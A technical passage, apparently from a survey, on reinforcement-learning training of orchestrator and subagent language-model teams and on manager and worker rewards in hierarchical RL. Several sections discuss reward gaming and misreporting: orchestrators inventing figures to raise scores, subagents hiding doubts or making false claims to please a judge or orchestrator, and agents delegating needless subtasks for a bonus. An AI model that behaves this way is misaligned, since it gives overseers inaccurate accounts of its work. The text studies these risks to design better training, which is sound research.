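A developer can also train the roles in turn, freezing the subagents while the orchestrator learns and then the reverse. Each role trains with a fixed partner, as in PARL, but both eventually improve. Zhang's survey gives the example of DEPART, which alternates between training a planner and training an executor, and combines frequent role-specific rewards with a less frequent reward for the whole task.

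The order of the phases can affect the result. Suppose the subagents initially use square kilometres 40% of the time, but the orchestrator assumes them only 30% of the time. If the orchestrator trains first and each phase runs until the behavior settles, both roles end up using square kilometres and score 0.9. If the subagents train first, both end up using hectares and score 0.7. Shorter phases would reduce this effect but bring back some of the instability that alternation is meant to avoid.

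Alternating between training the orchestrator and training the subagents doesn't shorten the subagents' horizon if their phase uses the shared outcome reward. In that case, the subagents adapt to the behavior of the frozen orchestrator.

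## One network for both roles or separate weights

To freeze the subagents while training the orchestrator, a developer needs separate weights for the subagents. These can be an older copy of the orchestrator's weights. If both roles run on the same current weights, every update changes both.

*UnityMAS-O* (2026), a framework for training teams, has a setting that assigns each role to a model. All roles can use one model and differ only in their prompts, as in Mo and colleagues' MATPO, or each role can have its own model, as in Hong and colleagues' M-GRPO. Between these extremes, the roles can share a large frozen model and each add a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter.

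### Where an orchestrator token's gradient goes

Suppose both roles share the weights $\theta$, and the orchestrator generates token $a_O$ in context $s_O$ with advantage $\hat{A}_O$. An update with a small step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta \hat{A}_O \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_O \mid s_O)$. To a first approximation, this changes the log-probability of a subagent's token $a_S$ in context $s_S$ by

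$$\eta\,\hat{A}_O\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_S \mid s_S)\cdot\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_O \mid s_O).$$

The dot product measures how much the two tokens depend on the same weights in the same way. If training reinforces the orchestrator for writing "confirmed" beside a figure, subagents may write "confirmed" more often too. The role prompts are part of $s_O$ and $s_S$, so the model can learn to behave differently in each role, but the dot product need not be zero.

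The most common adapter method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices. Apart from a scaling factor, each role then uses

$$W_{\text{role}} = W + U_{\text{role}}V_{\text{role}}.$$

An orchestrator token's gradient reaches only the orchestrator's $U$ and $V$. The subagent doesn't use those matrices, so the dot product is exactly zero. *GURU* (2026) uses this arrangement for a planner and a "grounder", which turns planned actions into code. Both use the same frozen 27-billion-parameter model, and the software sends each request to the right adapter. (The adapters learned from examples, without reinforcement learning.)

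*ExRole* (2026) trains one adapter for the whole team and activates different parts of it for different roles. An update from one role can still affect another through any part that both use.

| Arrangement | What an orchestrator token changes | Direct effect on subagents | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, role prompts | All the shared weights | Yes | Roles can interfere with each other |
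| Frozen model, one adapter per role | The orchestrator's adapter | None | Less transfer of skill |
| Separate models | The orchestrator's model | None | Memory, and less transfer of skill |

"None" refers only to the direct effect of an update. In co-training, updating the orchestrator still affects the subagents indirectly, because it changes the prompts they learn from.

### AT-GRPO

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared one shared model with a separate model for each role on nine benchmarks in *Stronger-MAS*. They first had to change how GRPO forms its groups, because GRPO compares several outputs from the same prompt, and a team's attempts share a prompt only at the start. In a team of a coder and a tester, each attempt has its own code and tests by the second turn, so the prompts differ and the outputs can't be grouped for comparison.

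Their method, AT-GRPO, forms a new group for each agent at each turn:

1. The model samples four candidate outputs from the agent's current context.
2. The software scores the candidates and computes their advantages within this group of four.
3. It carries out the highest-scoring candidate and passes the result to the next agent.
4. After the rollouts, the groups from all roles update one shared model, or each role's groups update that role's own model.

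The score is the sum of a team reward and a local reward for the role. In the coding team, the team reward is the share of reference tests that the program passes. The coder's local reward depends mainly on the same share, and the tester's depends mainly on whether a known correct program passes the tests that the tester wrote.

The software needs the scores in step 3 before the next agent acts, so a candidate's score can't reflect what later agents do with it. Zhao and colleagues justify this by assuming that a candidate with a higher immediate score is never less likely to lead to eventual success. That assumption is plausible for a program with reference tests, but less so for an orchestrator's plan, whose quality may not be apparent until the subagents have finished.

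The table gives the accuracy of both versions for Qwen3 models of two sizes:

| Benchmark | 1.7B, shared | 1.7B, separate | 8B, shared | 8B, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 10.0% | 11.5% | 96.0% | 98.0% |
| Plan-Path (routes on a grid) | 96.0% | 97.0% | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.9% | 24.0% | 30.3% | 33.1% |
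| APPS (coding) | 17.6% | 18.6% | 45.8% | 46.5% |
| CodeContests (coding) | 4.8% | 7.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| AIME24 (mathematics) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.0% |
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 16.7% | 18.3% | 35.2% | 40.0% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 39.6% | 35.2% | 56.8% | 56.6% |

Separate models did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons and shared models in four, mostly by small margins. Zhao and colleagues argue that separate models suit coding because writing programs and writing tests are different skills, while the two mathematics roles overlap and can benefit from each other's data. The smaller model's results broadly fit this explanation, but the larger model did better with separate weights on both AIME tests. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so its seven-point gap is two questions. The advantage of separate models in coding is more consistent, averaging 2.4 points for the smaller model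 and 1.2 for the larger.

The new grouping sometimes mattered much more than the choice of weights. With the 8B model, plain GRPO reached 30% on Sokoban, while AT-GRPO reached at least 96% with either shared or separate weights. But on Plan-Path, plain GRPO reached 96%, matching AT-GRPO's better result.

Some of the local rewards give strong hints. In Plan-Path, the planner's local reward depends mainly on whether its move lies on a shortest path to the goal. Zhao and colleagues therefore also trained with an "outcome-only" reward, which gives one point for solving the task and one for a valid output format. Accuracy fell from 96% to 93% on Sokoban and from 93% to 89% on Plan-Path, and stayed at 99.5% on Sudoku, so these tasks didn't need the hints. The starting figures match those of the shared 8B model, so the ablation doesn't show whether separate models would also do well without hints.

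Separately trained models can become very specialized. On Plan-Path, the 1.7B team with separate models scored 96% in one experiment. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, it scored 6%, below the 10% it scored before training. One role writes a program and the other returns a list of moves, so some of this drop may come from outputs in the wrong format.

### ReMA and MALT

In *ReMA*, Wan, Li and colleagues (2025) divided reasoning between a high-level agent that plans and monitors and a low-level agent that works out the solution. For tasks with a single exchange, they used two copies of a model and froze one while training the other. For longer exchanges, they used one model with two role prompts, which avoided moving models on and off the GPU and allowed larger training batches.

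One experiment compared a single model shared by both roles with separate models for each role, using 133 mathematics problems. Both arrangements eventually solved nearly all of the problems, but the shared model learned noticeably faster. This is weak evidence for sharing in general, because the experiment measured how fast the models learned a small training set, not how well they did on new problems. Each training update to the shared model also changed both roles at once. If the separate models were updated in turns, as in the single-exchange experiments, part of the difference could come from the update schedule.

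*MALT* (Motwani, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of training roles separately. A generator proposes an answer, a verifier criticizes it and a refiner writes the final version. All three start as the same eight-billion-parameter model. For each question, the model produces three answers, three critiques of each answer and three refined answers from each critique, for a total of 27 final answers. A critique's value is the share of its refined answers that are correct, and an initial answer's value is the average value of its critiques. Outputs with values above 0.5 count as good. *MALT* then trains a separate adapter for each role on that role's good outputs, and also trains the verifier and refiner on pairs of good and bad outputs.

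The trained team scored 57.25% on the MATH benchmark with a majority vote over three attempts, compared with 53.5% for the untrained team. Replacing the trained model in one role with the original model lowered the score to between 54.25% and 55.25%. Training each role seems to help, although the drops are only slightly larger than the variation between test samples. Motwani and colleagues didn't train one shared model on all three roles' data, so the results don't show that using separate weights caused the gain.

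MALT also shows that a role with its own weights can still be trained on the downstream effects of its output. The generator's training depends on what the verifier and refiner do with its answer, even though no gradient passes between the adapters.

### Interference, imbalance and memory

Training a shared model requires a compromise when an update that helps the orchestrator harms the subagents. In *Multi²*, Park and Kwon (2026) found that separate adapters for a planner and an executor clearly outperformed one shared adapter on simulated science tasks. Their planner learned by imitation and their executor by reinforcement learning, so the shared adapter had to combine two training methods as well as two roles.

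Differences in how much text each role produces can also unbalance training. If the orchestrator writes 1,000 tokens and three subagents write 3,000 each, the subagents account for 90% of a simple average over tokens. Wan and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging within each turn first, so long turns don't dominate.

But averaging within each output can cause the opposite problem, as Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* They trained three kinds of team at three model sizes on mathematics and code, using either one adapter for all roles or one for each type of role. They gave every role the same final score. When all roles shared an adapter, those that made a short final decision contributed far more than an equal share of the gradient, and those that solved the problems learned slowly.

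A likely reason is that the gradients of different tokens partly cancel when averaged. If they were independent and equally large, the average over a 25-token decision would be ten times as large as the average over a 2,500-token solution.

Separate adapters learned faster than a shared adapter and usually reached higher accuracy. But when Zeng and colleagues reweighted the roles, the shared adapter learned as fast and reached the same peak accuracy. Most of the shared adapter's apparent disadvantage in these experiments therefore came from poor weighting rather than incompatible roles.

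When the roles had separate adapters and each team had three workers, the workers' adapter took three optimizer steps for every training step. The adapter could then drift, and accuracy fell after peaking. Merging the three steps into one delayed the decline.

Separate models also need more memory. Full training in a common mixed-precision setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model, not counting memory for its contexts. A second trainable model doubles this. An adapter is much smaller. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 131,000 parameters, less than 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. *OpenTinker* (Zhu and You, 2026) describes software that trains many adapters on one base model while keeping their updates and checkpoints separate.

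Separate weights also limit what the roles can learn from each other. If a shared model learns as a subagent that a park can lose its status, it may use that lesson when it merges reports as orchestrator. An orchestrator with separate weights has to learn it from its own rollouts.

### Habits from the orchestrator role

The same transfer can undermine an attempt to shorten a subagent's horizon. Suppose a developer gives the subagents only subtask rewards and trains the orchestrator on the final score. Separate weights prevent the final score from directly reinforcing a subagent's tokens, but if the roles share weights, training the orchestrator on that score also changes the model that runs the subagents, as described by the dot product above.

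Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, train one model in two roles with different rewards. A searcher collects evidence, and a generator answers or abstains. The searcher earns a reward if the evidence is sufficient and the generator doesn't abstain, whether or not the answer is correct. When the evidence is sufficient, the generator's reward depends on whether its answer is correct. Each update to the shared weights uses the sum of both roles' losses, so the correctness of answers can still affect how the searcher behaves.

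In the parks example, a final score that gives no credit for blank cells would train the orchestrator to fill them with guesses. Subagents with the same weights might begin to guess too. A subtask grader could discourage this by penalizing unsupported figures, but only if it can detect them. Broader dispositions could also carry over. If the orchestrator learns to choose whatever raises the final score hours later, the model may also do so when it acts as a subagent, even if nothing after its report affects its subagent reward.

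Subagent training could also influence the orchestrator when the two share weights. If most of the training text comes from subagents with subtask rewards, the orchestrator may account less for what happens after its next step.

Freezing the subagents prevents this during the run, but perhaps only until the next model generation. If the developer then uses the newly trained orchestrator's weights for both roles, the subagents inherit whatever the orchestrator learned from the final score, even though no subagent token ever received that score. Merging the orchestrator's adapter into the base model, or training a new model on the orchestrator's transcripts, could have the same effect. A developer who relies on separate weights to limit a subagent's horizon therefore has to keep them separate across generations.

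### Evidence for carry-over

Zeng and colleagues found direct evidence that skills can carry over from solo training to teamwork. They trained a model to solve problems alone, then used it in every role of a team with an orchestrator, three workers and a synthesizer that writes the final answer. This team matched or beat teams trained together. Most of the benefit may have come from the workers, whose job is close to solving a problem alone, so the result doesn't show that the model became a better orchestrator.

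Transfer was much weaker in Zhao and colleagues' Plan-Path experiment. Models trained alone in each role scored 16% as a team, compared with 96% for models trained together. The amount of transfer probably depends on how similar the work is.

These experiments measured accuracy. They didn't test whether a subagent inherits a tendency to guess, or to plan for the final score, from training in the orchestrator role. The shared gradient and the transfer of skills suggest that such tendencies can carry over, but the strength of any such effect would have to be measured.

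### An experiment to measure it

A developer could train two orchestrators from the same model, both with frozen subagents, on tables with some missing information. The first gets no points for a blank cell and no penalty for a wrong one, so it can raise its score by guessing. The second gets partial credit for "unknown" and loses points for errors.

The developer would then run both trained models as subagents on the same stored prompts and search results, with a requested figure missing from some of the results. The prompts need to be stored because the two orchestrators would word their own requests differently. Neither model has trained as a subagent in this experiment, so if the first invents figures more often, the habit came from the orchestrator role. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 700 prompts for each model, and the developer should repeat the training several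 times to rule out a difference between runs.

A second stage could test whether subtask rewards remove the guessing habit. The developer would continue training both roles, rewarding the orchestrator with the final score and the subagents with subtask rewards. One condition would use shared weights and the other separate adapters. If guessing persists only with shared weights, and mainly where the subtask grader can't check the figures, the orchestrator's training is probably sustaining it.

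The developer could check whether a longer horizon also carries over by reusing the prompt test that distinguishes planning from habit. The developer would add a sentence to some stored prompts saying that the orchestrator leaves a cell blank whenever a report expresses doubt. If the subagent has inherited the longer horizon, it should hide its doubts more often when the prompt includes that sentence.

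## Manager and worker rewards in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Researchers gave managers and workers different rewards long before language models could delegate. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the manager is a higher-level policy that chooses subtasks, and the worker is a lower-level policy that carries them out. The manager corresponds to the orchestrator and the worker to the subagent. But most of the early systems moved through mazes or controlled simulated robots, where software can measure exactly whether the worker completed the subtask.

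### Feudal reinforcement learning

*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) proposed a strict hierarchy in which each manager sets tasks for the level below and decides how to reward that level.

Under reward hiding, a worker is rewarded for completing the task its manager set, whether or not this helps the manager with its own task. A worker that fails its task gets nothing, even if its actions happen to achieve the manager's goal. Because workers are rewarded even for completing tasks the manager was mistaken to set, they can become competent before the system has ever reached its top-level goal.

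The other rule is information hiding. A worker isn't told what task its manager was given, and a manager doesn't observe how its worker completes a task. The manager only needs to be told whether the worker succeeded and at what cost.

Together, these rules end the worker's horizon when its task ends. Whether the task was worth setting affects only the manager's reward.

Dayan and Hinton tested the idea in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. They divided the maze into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for each region. A manager could order a move to a neighboring region or a search for the goal within the current one. It updated its estimates only when the levels below carried out its order, so it never learned from a success reached in some other way.

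At first, the feudal system took longer to find the goal than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted moves on impossible or badly placed orders. Later it learned much faster, because one high-level order could send it to a distant region. The same pattern appeared when the goal moved. The system was slow to stop searching the old location, but then learned faster because its lower levels had already learned to navigate.

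The lower levels had also learned to carry out orders that no current route needed. This helped when the goal moved, but Dayan and Hinton note that it can be very inefficient on a task that never changes. They also say they made little effort to tune either system, so the speed comparison is rough.

They describe independent work by Jameson (1992) that compared two ways of rewarding the low-level agent in a hierarchy that learned to balance a pole. In one system, the agent's reward depended on how closely it followed commands from the level above. In the other, both levels received the same reward from the environment. Both systems learned to balance the pole for long periods, so a hierarchy could learn without reward hiding.

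### MAXQ and two kinds of optimality

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) describes more precisely what a worker's reward leaves out. In MAXQ, a programmer divides a task into subtasks. Each subtask has a condition for ending, a set of permitted actions (which can include other subtasks), and a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that depends on how the subtask ends and is used only in learning.

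MAXQ splits the value of starting subtask $a$ in state $s$, as part of a larger task $i$, into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

$V(a,s)$ is the reward expected while $a$ runs, and $C(i,s,a)$ is the reward expected from the end of $a$ to the end of $i$.

In Dietterich's main example, a taxi loses one point for every action and gains 20 for delivering a passenger. Suppose the taxi needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick them up, seven moves to reach the destination and one action to drop them off. The total for these ten actions is 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ stores this total in separate parts, with −1 for the first move, 0 for the rest of the navigation to the passenger, −1 for the rest of the pickup task and +12 for everything after that. The navigation subtask therefore has a value of −1, while the 12 points that follow the pickup belong to the top-level task.

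Dietterich then distinguishes two standards for the whole system:

- A **hierarchically optimal** policy earns the highest total reward of any policy that fits the hierarchy.
- A **recursively optimal** policy solves each subtask as well as possible on its own terms, given how the subtasks below it behave.

MAXQ's learning algorithm provably converges to a recursively optimal policy, which can be worse than a hierarchically optimal one.

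### A room with two exits

Suppose a robot has to leave a room through one of two doors and reach a goal outside, and it loses one point for every step. The worker's subtask is to leave the room, and it receives the same pseudo-reward for using either door.

| Exit | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Far door | 5 | 4 | 9 |

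The worker takes the near door, and the whole journey takes 13 steps instead of 9. This is recursively optimal because the worker left by the shortest route and the rest of the system then took the shortest route from that door, so more training wouldn't help. The earlier example has the same structure, since report A scored higher than report B on the subtask but led to fewer correct final tables.

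Dietterich uses a similar maze to show how pseudo-rewards can fix the problem. If the worker receives a pseudo-reward of −10 at the near door and −4 at the far one, its totals become −13 and −9, so it chooses the far door.

From this starting point, any difference of more than two points between the doors would work, but a guess that works here can fail from another. Suppose the robot starts one step from the near door and six from the far one. The full journeys take 11 and 10 steps, so the far door is still better, but with a difference of only three points the worker would choose the near door. To set a difference that works from every starting point, the programmer has to know how far each door is from the goal, which is part of what the system was supposed to learn.

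The system can also learn these values. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts with guesses, solves the subtasks, replaces the guesses with the computed values, and repeats. The method converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the repeated solving can take as long as solving the problem without a hierarchy. It is simpler to define a separate subtask for each door and let the manager choose between them.

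Dietterich still prefers recursive optimality in most cases, because a worker that only has to leave the room can ignore where the goal is and use the same behavior for every goal, although that behavior isn't always the best. A worker that minimizes the whole journey has to know the goal's location and may need a different route for each goal. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a designer can make this choice separately for each subtask, by giving a worker the relevant information as a parameter. The reward has to use that information too, because a worker that knows the destination but is rewarded for leaving quickly will still take the near door.

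In one navigation task, MAXQ learned about three times as fast as ordinary Q-learning when its subtasks ignored irrelevant information, and much more slowly than Q-learning when they didn't. Ordinary Q-learning eventually did slightly better, reaching the goal in about one step fewer on average.

A badly defined subtask can prevent the robot from reaching the goal at all. Dietterich considers a version of the maze in which the subtask for the second room counts as complete when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most squares a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room, leaves it again and repeats this forever, while each worker completes its own subtask every time.

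### FeUdal Networks

MAXQ relies on a programmer to define the subtasks. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) trained a manager to set its own goals in video games. The manager represents the state of the game as a vector $s_t$ and outputs a direction $g_t$ in which the state should move over the next $c$ steps, with $c = 10$ in the experiments. The worker chooses the individual actions.

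The worker receives an intrinsic reward, meaning one that comes from inside the system rather than from the game:

$$r_t^I = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}).$$

The cosine is 1 if the state moved in exactly the direction the manager set, 0 if it moved at right angles to that direction, and −1 if it moved the opposite way. The reward is the average of this cosine over the last $c$ goals.

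The manager learns from the game's reward alone. Its update is

$$\nabla g_t = A_t^M\,\nabla_\theta \cos(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)),$$

where the advantage $A_t^M$ is the return from the game minus the manager's estimate of that return. If the game went better than expected, the update turns the goal towards the direction in which the state actually moved. If it went worse, the goal turns away. This happens whether or not the worker followed the goal, whereas Dayan and Hinton's managers ignored the results of disobedience. Vezhnevets and colleagues justify their update by assuming that the worker will learn to follow its goals.

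They also relax reward hiding. The worker maximizes $R_t + \alpha R_t^I$, where $R_t$ is its return from the game, $R_t^I$ is its intrinsic return and $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The worker can therefore learn from consequences that arrive after its current goal has expired, but its discount factor limits how distant those consequences can be. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the discount factor was 0.99 for the worker and 0.999 for the manager, so a reward 500 steps away kept less than 1% of its value for the worker but about 61% for the manager.

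Vezhnevets and colleagues changed one part of the design at a time:

| Change | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| The worker received only the intrinsic reward | Worse than the full system, but better than the next three versions |
| The manager learned through gradients from the worker, with no intrinsic reward | Much worse |
| The manager learned by an ordinary policy gradient | Much worse |
| Goals were fixed positions instead of directions | Much worse |
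| The manager looked one step ahead instead of ten | Worse, but less so than with most other changes |

Full reward hiding worked fairly well, but the worker did better when it also learned from the game's score. Scores on Gravitar and Amidar rose with the weight on the intrinsic reward, while a lower weight worked better on some other games.

On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare, the full system solved the first room within 200 million observations and later scored up to 2,600 points. An ordinary recurrent network needed more than 300 million observations to solve the room. These curves average the five best of 100 runs with different settings, so a typical run would do worse. The ordinary network scored higher than the full system on Seaquest, Breakout and Alien. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest that distant rewards matter little in Seaquest and Breakout.

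### HIRO and the changing worker

A manager learns the value of a goal from the results that follow, and those results depend on the worker's skill at the time. Suppose a manager sets a goal of moving a simulated four-legged robot five meters east. Early in training, the worker moves the robot only one meter, so the goal is recorded as leading to one meter of progress and a low reward. Once the worker can cover five meters, that record is a misleading guide to the goal's value.

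A developer can avoid this by training the manager only on new attempts, but algorithms that reuse old experience usually need far fewer attempts. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called HIRO that corrects the old records. It keeps the recorded states, actions and rewards, and replaces the goal with one that would make the current worker likely to take the same actions. For a worker $\mu$ that adds random noise to its actions, this means choosing the goal $\tilde g$ that minimizes

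$$\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \big\lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\tilde g_i$ is the part of the goal that remains at step $i$. The software compares ten candidates: the original goal, the movement that actually occurred and eight random goals close to that movement. In the example, it might replace "five meters east" with "one meter east", which correctly describes what the current worker would do.

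HIRO's worker receives no reward from the environment. Its reward is the negative distance between its current state and the goal state the manager set, so HIRO follows reward hiding in full.

In tests by Nachum and colleagues, HIRO succeeded 99% of the time when the robot had to walk around a maze, 92% when it had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a gap and cross it. Their adaptation of FeUdal Networks, which kept the main ideas but left out the original's specialized memory, never succeeded. A single policy with no hierarchy made almost no progress.

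Without relabeling, HIRO did quite well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on the two with blocks. In another variant, Nachum and colleagues trained the worker first and then froze it, which also solves the problem of outdated records. This variant did better at a simple object-gathering task but worse at the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed new skills at later stages. Freezing a subagent involves a similar trade-off.

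In a later comparison on the ant maze, *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) also found that relabeling sped up learning. HIRO's relabeling outperformed hindsight relabeling, which treats the outcome the worker reached as if it had been the goal.

These successes are weaker evidence for separate worker rewards than they seem. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tried to isolate the benefits of hierarchy and found that most came from better exploration. Simpler exploration methods without a hierarchy performed about as well. But the tasks were fully observed, so the experiments didn't test a common reason for using subagents, which is that one context can't hold everything.

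### What carries over to language models

Recursive and hierarchical optimality also differ for language models, but an orchestrator can use language to close the gap between them more flexibly. In *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a manager gave a worker instructions in words, but generating coherent sentences was still difficult. A modern orchestrator can easily write the equivalent of "leave by the far door", such as "list the areas in square kilometres, in the format of the final table". If the subtask grader checks these requirements, the subagent can learn to write the more useful report without receiving the final score.

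But a written goal is harder to grade. HIRO can score any of its goals with a distance, and FeUdal Networks can use a cosine, while a written request may need a judge that can make mistakes. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) rewards subagents for their own subtasks. It can check these exactly in a crafting game, but uses a language model as the judge for long documents and web research.

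Subagents can also mislead the orchestrator, because it usually has only their reports, whereas a manager in a maze observes where the worker ended up. Applying Dayan and Hinton's rule of learning only from obeyed orders would require a reliable way to tell whether the subagent had obeyed. Information hiding makes this harder because it removes the details that could expose a false report.

*Avalon-M1* cites Dayan and Hinton for the idea that managers work on longer timescales, but it departs from both of their rules, reward hiding and information hiding, because its agents share one reward and can read each other's full records of work. Sharing weights between roles also weakens reward hiding. HIRO avoids this problem by using separate networks for the manager and the worker.

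A hierarchy of decisions doesn't have to come with a hierarchy of horizons. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, trained a single language model to write a subgoal and then choose actions to achieve it. If $G$ is the return from the current step to the end of the task, $o$ the subgoal and $a$ the action, the advantages for planning and acting are

$$A^{\text{high}} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s,o] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s], \qquad A^{\text{low}} = \mathbb{E}[G \mid s,o,a] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s,o].$$

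Both advantages include rewards up to the end of the task, so this method, like most of the finer credit methods described earlier, doesn't shorten the lower level's horizon. With a seven-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 97.4% of simulated household tasks, 6.6 percentage points more than the best earlier method, and on 83.3% of shopping tasks, 8.3 points more.

A changing worker is less of a problem for methods such as GRPO, which mostly train on recent rollouts. To reuse older rollouts with HIRO's correction, a developer would search for a new subtask prompt that makes the current subagent likely to write the old report. The developer could calculate that likelihood with the subagent's model, but the prompt that makes the report most likely might dictate it word for word. Training on such prompts would teach the orchestrator to write its subagents' answers, so the developer would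 have to restrict which prompts the search could consider.

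## Subtask rewards that agree with the final outcome

In the two-exit example, the worker got a higher reward for taking the near door, although the far door led to a shorter journey. A subtask reward avoids this mistake if the worker can never lower the expected final score by raising its own reward while every other instance behaves as before.

### The alignment condition

Let $h$ be a subagent's context just before it writes its report, $r(h,y)$ the subtask reward for report $y$, and $R$ the team's final score. For any two reports $y$ and $y'$, the condition is

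$$r(h,y) > r(h,y') \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid h,y] \ge \mathbb{E}[R \mid h,y'].$$

The expectation averages over everything that happens after the report. *Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) calls this property local–global alignment. Its version is stricter because it also requires reports with equal subtask rewards to have equal expected final scores, a condition that a pass-or-fail check would rarely meet.

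A shared outcome reward meets the condition because $r$ equals $R$, but it is noisy. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, an earlier work on teams of learning agents, calls aligned rewards "factored" and points out that a reward usually can't be both perfectly factored and perfectly easy to learn from. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* recommends difference rewards, which compare the team's score with its score under some alternative to the agent's action. They are always factored and usually easier to learn from than a shared score. The credit-by-removal methods described earlier use the same idea.

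Training on a subtask reward can lower final success even if the reward ranks reports correctly in each context, because training changes habits across many contexts at once. Suppose shorter reports raise the subtask reward by 0.5 and final success by 1 percentage point on one type of task, but lower the reward by 0.1 and final success by 30 points on another, equally common type. The average subtask reward then rises by 0.2, while average final success falls by 14.5 points. A proof in *Optimas* does not account for this possibility, because it infers from a higher average reward that the reward is at least as high on almost every input. The problem disappears if differences in the subtask reward are proportional to differences in the expected final score, which is what the method's training aims for.

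### Dependent subtasks and bad requests

A subtask reward that agrees with the final outcome at the start of training can stop agreeing with it when the other subagents change. Suppose the orchestrator can read 6,000 tokens of reports, and a grader rewards detail. While two subagents write 1,000 tokens each, the third can expand its report to 3,000 without harm. Once all three write 3,000, the software has to cut a third of the text, and rows go missing from the final table.

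The condition also covers only one change at a time, so a team with an aligned reward can still keep using hectares if both roles would have to switch together.

Bad requests cause a different failure. Suppose the orchestrator asks for every North Island area that has ever been a national park. A grader that checks the report against this request gives full marks for including Te Urewera, and the orchestrator then copies the extra row into its table. Under Dayan and Hinton's rule of reward hiding, this is the intended result, because the orchestrator, as manager, should lose reward for a bad request. A developer who wants the subagent to point out the missing date needs to give the grader the user's question as well.

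### Four sources of a subtask reward

| Source | What it sees | Main cost | How a subagent can raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | The output and a reference answer or rule | Writing references or tests | Neglect whatever the check leaves out |
| Judge model | The prompt and report, and sometimes the search log and a reference | A model call for each report | Write what the judge finds convincing |
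| Orchestrator's rating | The report and the overall plan, but usually not the searches | A few extra tokens | Sound more certain than the evidence allows |
| Learned predictor | The subagent's input and output | Many team runs for training and updating | Exploit the predictor's errors, or mislead the orchestrator in ways that raise the final score |

Automatic checks work well when software can verify the subtask exactly, as in Gandhi and colleagues' crafting game. After 100 training steps, agents whose subagents received their own scores completed 89% of test tasks, compared with 79% when every subagent received the top-level agent's score. Both versions gave each level of delegation equal weight in training. Without that weighting, the figures were 75% and 61%.

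The crafting game suits subtask rewards because a subagent's item is usually an ingredient for the final one, so the subtask and final rewards rarely conflict. An exact check also doesn't ensure that a subtask was worth delegating. When Gandhi and colleagues gave agents a bonus for each successful subtask, the agents delegated many easy and unnecessary ones. Where no check or judge is available, their method can use the top-level task's success instead, which makes the subtask reward a shared outcome reward again.

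A judge can assess reports that no simple rule covers. In Wu, Liu and colleagues' method, LEAD-RL, the judge receives the user's question, the reference answer, the subtask prompt, the report and the subagent's search results. It doesn't receive the orchestrator's final answer or learn whether that answer was correct. It labels the report helpful, neutral or harmful, and any label with a confidence below 0.8 counts as neutral.

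The label limits the team's advantage $A$ without adding a separate reward. A helpful report receives $\max(A,0)$, a harmful one $\min(A,0)$ and a neutral one $A$. In the earlier example of four teams, the accurate reports would receive +1 in team A and 0 in team C, instead of +1 and −1. The false reports would receive 0 in team B and −1 in team D, so training would no longer reinforce the false entry in the winning team. The method then scales these values down for teams with more subagents. Every nonzero advantage still comes from the final score, so the judge can block an update but can't shorten the horizon of the updates it allows.

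On BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, LEAD-RL was 2.49 percentage points more accurate than joint training with a shared score. It also needed 24.5% fewer steps on the critical path, which counts the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent in each round of delegation. But joint training had lowered accuracy, so LEAD-RL gained only about one point over the model before reinforcement learning.

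The judge in LEAD-RL needs a reference answer, which many real tasks lack. Zhang also warns that a judge from the same model family as the agents can drift together with them until its scores are uninformative.

An orchestrator can rate a subagent's report without a reference answer, and it can judge the report by what the larger task requires. If it gives the rating before the final score arrives, the rating resembles the approval in Farquhar and colleagues' myopic method, because it can include a forecast of the report's usefulness without depending on what happens later. But the orchestrator usually can't check the subagent's searches, so a false claim about two official sources could raise the rating as easily as it raised the final score.

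### How Optimas keeps local rewards aligned

Optimas learns a separate reward for each component of an AI system, such as a model that rewrites questions or one that writes the answer. The rewards share one language model, which reads a component's input and output, and each component has its own final layer that produces the score. The training data come from pairs of outputs:

1. The software runs the system up to a component and samples two outputs from it.
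2. It runs the later components on each output and estimates the average final score.
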